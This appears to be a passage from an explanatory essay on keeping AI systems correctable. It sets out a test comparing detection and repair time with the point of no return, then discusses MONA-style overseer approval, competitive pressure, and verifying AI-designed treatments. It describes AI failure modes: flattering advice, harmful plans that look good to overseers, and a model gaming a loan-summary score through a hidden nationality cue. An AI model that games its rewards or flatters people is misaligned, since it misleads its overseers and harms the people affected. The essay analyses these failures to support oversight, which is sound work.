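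Hiring more examiners would help only for a while. If the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the staff gives them 2.6 more years before it exceeds their capacity. Naito therefore proposes capping the work that enters review each month, measured by countable features such as pages and claims, and delaying the rest. In a simulation with assumed values, the cap gained a median of three years over improving review alone, but the advantage disappeared in most simulated cases if the cap's effect on workload faded within about six years. More time also helps only with errors that a reviewer could recognise given that time.

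### Comparing detection time with the point of no return

A simple test can help to decide when people may safely let an AI system act and correct it later. Let D be the longest time it is likely to take before someone detects a serious harm, R the time needed to stop and repair it, and U the time after which nobody can repair it. People can rely on correction only if

D + R < U

Suppose a welfare agency lets an AI system set weekly payments, and an error makes some of them £10 too low. Every three months, auditors recalculate a random sample of payments by hand, so they should find the error within three months. The agency needs another two months to fix the system and repay people, who by then are each owed about £220. The most serious permanent harm would be someone losing her home after falling behind on rent, which in this example takes at least eight months. Finding and correcting the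 error should take at most five months, so the agency can repay people before anyone loses her home.

Suppose an AI system designs a bacterium that breaks down plastic, and a company wants to release it into a river. If the bacterium also harms fish, biologists would probably notice after two years, but within two weeks it would have spread too far to remove. The decision to release it fails the test by a wide margin, however confident the AI system is.

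| Decision | D | R | U | Can people correct it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set payments, with audits | 3 months | 2 months | 8 months | Yes |
| Set payments, without audits | 3 years | 2 months | 8 months | No |
| Release the bacterium into a river | 2 years | 1 month | 2 weeks | No |
| Test it in a sealed tank with fish | 2 years | 1 day | 5 years, the life of the seal | Yes |

Whether a decision passes depends on both the decision and the checks around it. The audits let people correct the payments, and the tank gives biologists time to find out about the fish. If nobody can detect a harm and nobody is looking for it, D has no limit and the decision fails.

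The test has weaknesses. People have to estimate D for harms they may not have thought of. Decisions that each pass the test can still add up to something irreversible, as when a government gradually stops needing its citizens. Someone therefore also has to apply the test to the whole series. A strict reading would also forbid every new medicine, since a new medicine might cause a stroke, which nobody can undo. For harms like that, the test can only protect future patients, and a staged release has to limit how many people are harmed early.

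### Is foresight any better than hindsight?

People who cannot recognise a harm after it has happened may be no better at foreseeing it. The overseer in MONA has the same limited judgement as the people who would otherwise complain, and she has less information because she doesn't see the results.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that she does not have to recognise a bad plan. If she cannot see what a step is for, she gives it no extra approval, so training does not reinforce it. Her ignorance then tends to make the agent less useful rather than less safe. This is an advantage over complaints, which leave a system unchanged when people fail to understand what it did. But the reply covers only plans that look pointless to her. If a harmful plan looks good, she will approve it, and training will make such plans more common. The people who preferred flattering advice about their own quarrels would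 probably have approved it in advance too.

AI-assisted judgement could let overseers approve more ambitious plans, but they would have to trust the assistant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who uses a prediction market to forecast how well each loan summary will work. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick.

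### Who would accept the restriction?

A company that limits its AI to what people can judge may lose customers to one that does not. In the programming test, the MONA model wrote better programs but the ordinary model had the higher measured score, so a customer who saw only the scores would buy the ordinary model.

Rules that bind every company equally could reduce this pressure. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, shared industry standards and compatible international approaches. Such rules would remove the disadvantage only if they included the restriction and other countries adopted something similar. The pressure is also weaker where customers or insurers would pay for the damage, as a grid operator might after a blackout. The objection is therefore most serious for harms that fall on third parties or that nobody traces to the product.

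### Discoveries that people cannot check themselves

The restriction could also lead to deaths. Marklund and colleagues point out that much of the promise of very capable AI is that it could do things people do not know how to do, such as cure cancer. If doctors had to understand a treatment before anyone could use it, patients might wait decades for one that works.

People can often judge a result without understanding how it came about. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before scientists discovered how it works. A randomised trial can show that a drug saves lives even if nobody can follow the AI system's reasons for choosing it, and a machine-checked proof can similarly show that a theorem is true. Requiring that people be able to check the result would therefore rule out far fewer useful results than requiring that they understand the plan. MONA is closer to the second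 rule, which makes more sense for an agent acting on its own in the world than for one that proposes drugs for testing.

Checking still takes time, and the delay can do harm. Suppose a trial of an AI-designed treatment takes two years. If the treatment is sound, it would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, so waiting for the trial would mean 4,000 avoidable deaths. If it has a hidden flaw, releasing it immediately would save nobody and cause 50,000 deaths before anyone noticed. On these numbers, waiting is better if the chance of a flaw is above about 7 per cent. For a treatment that nobody understands, people may have no good way to tell whether the chance is 2 per cent or 20 until the trial is over.
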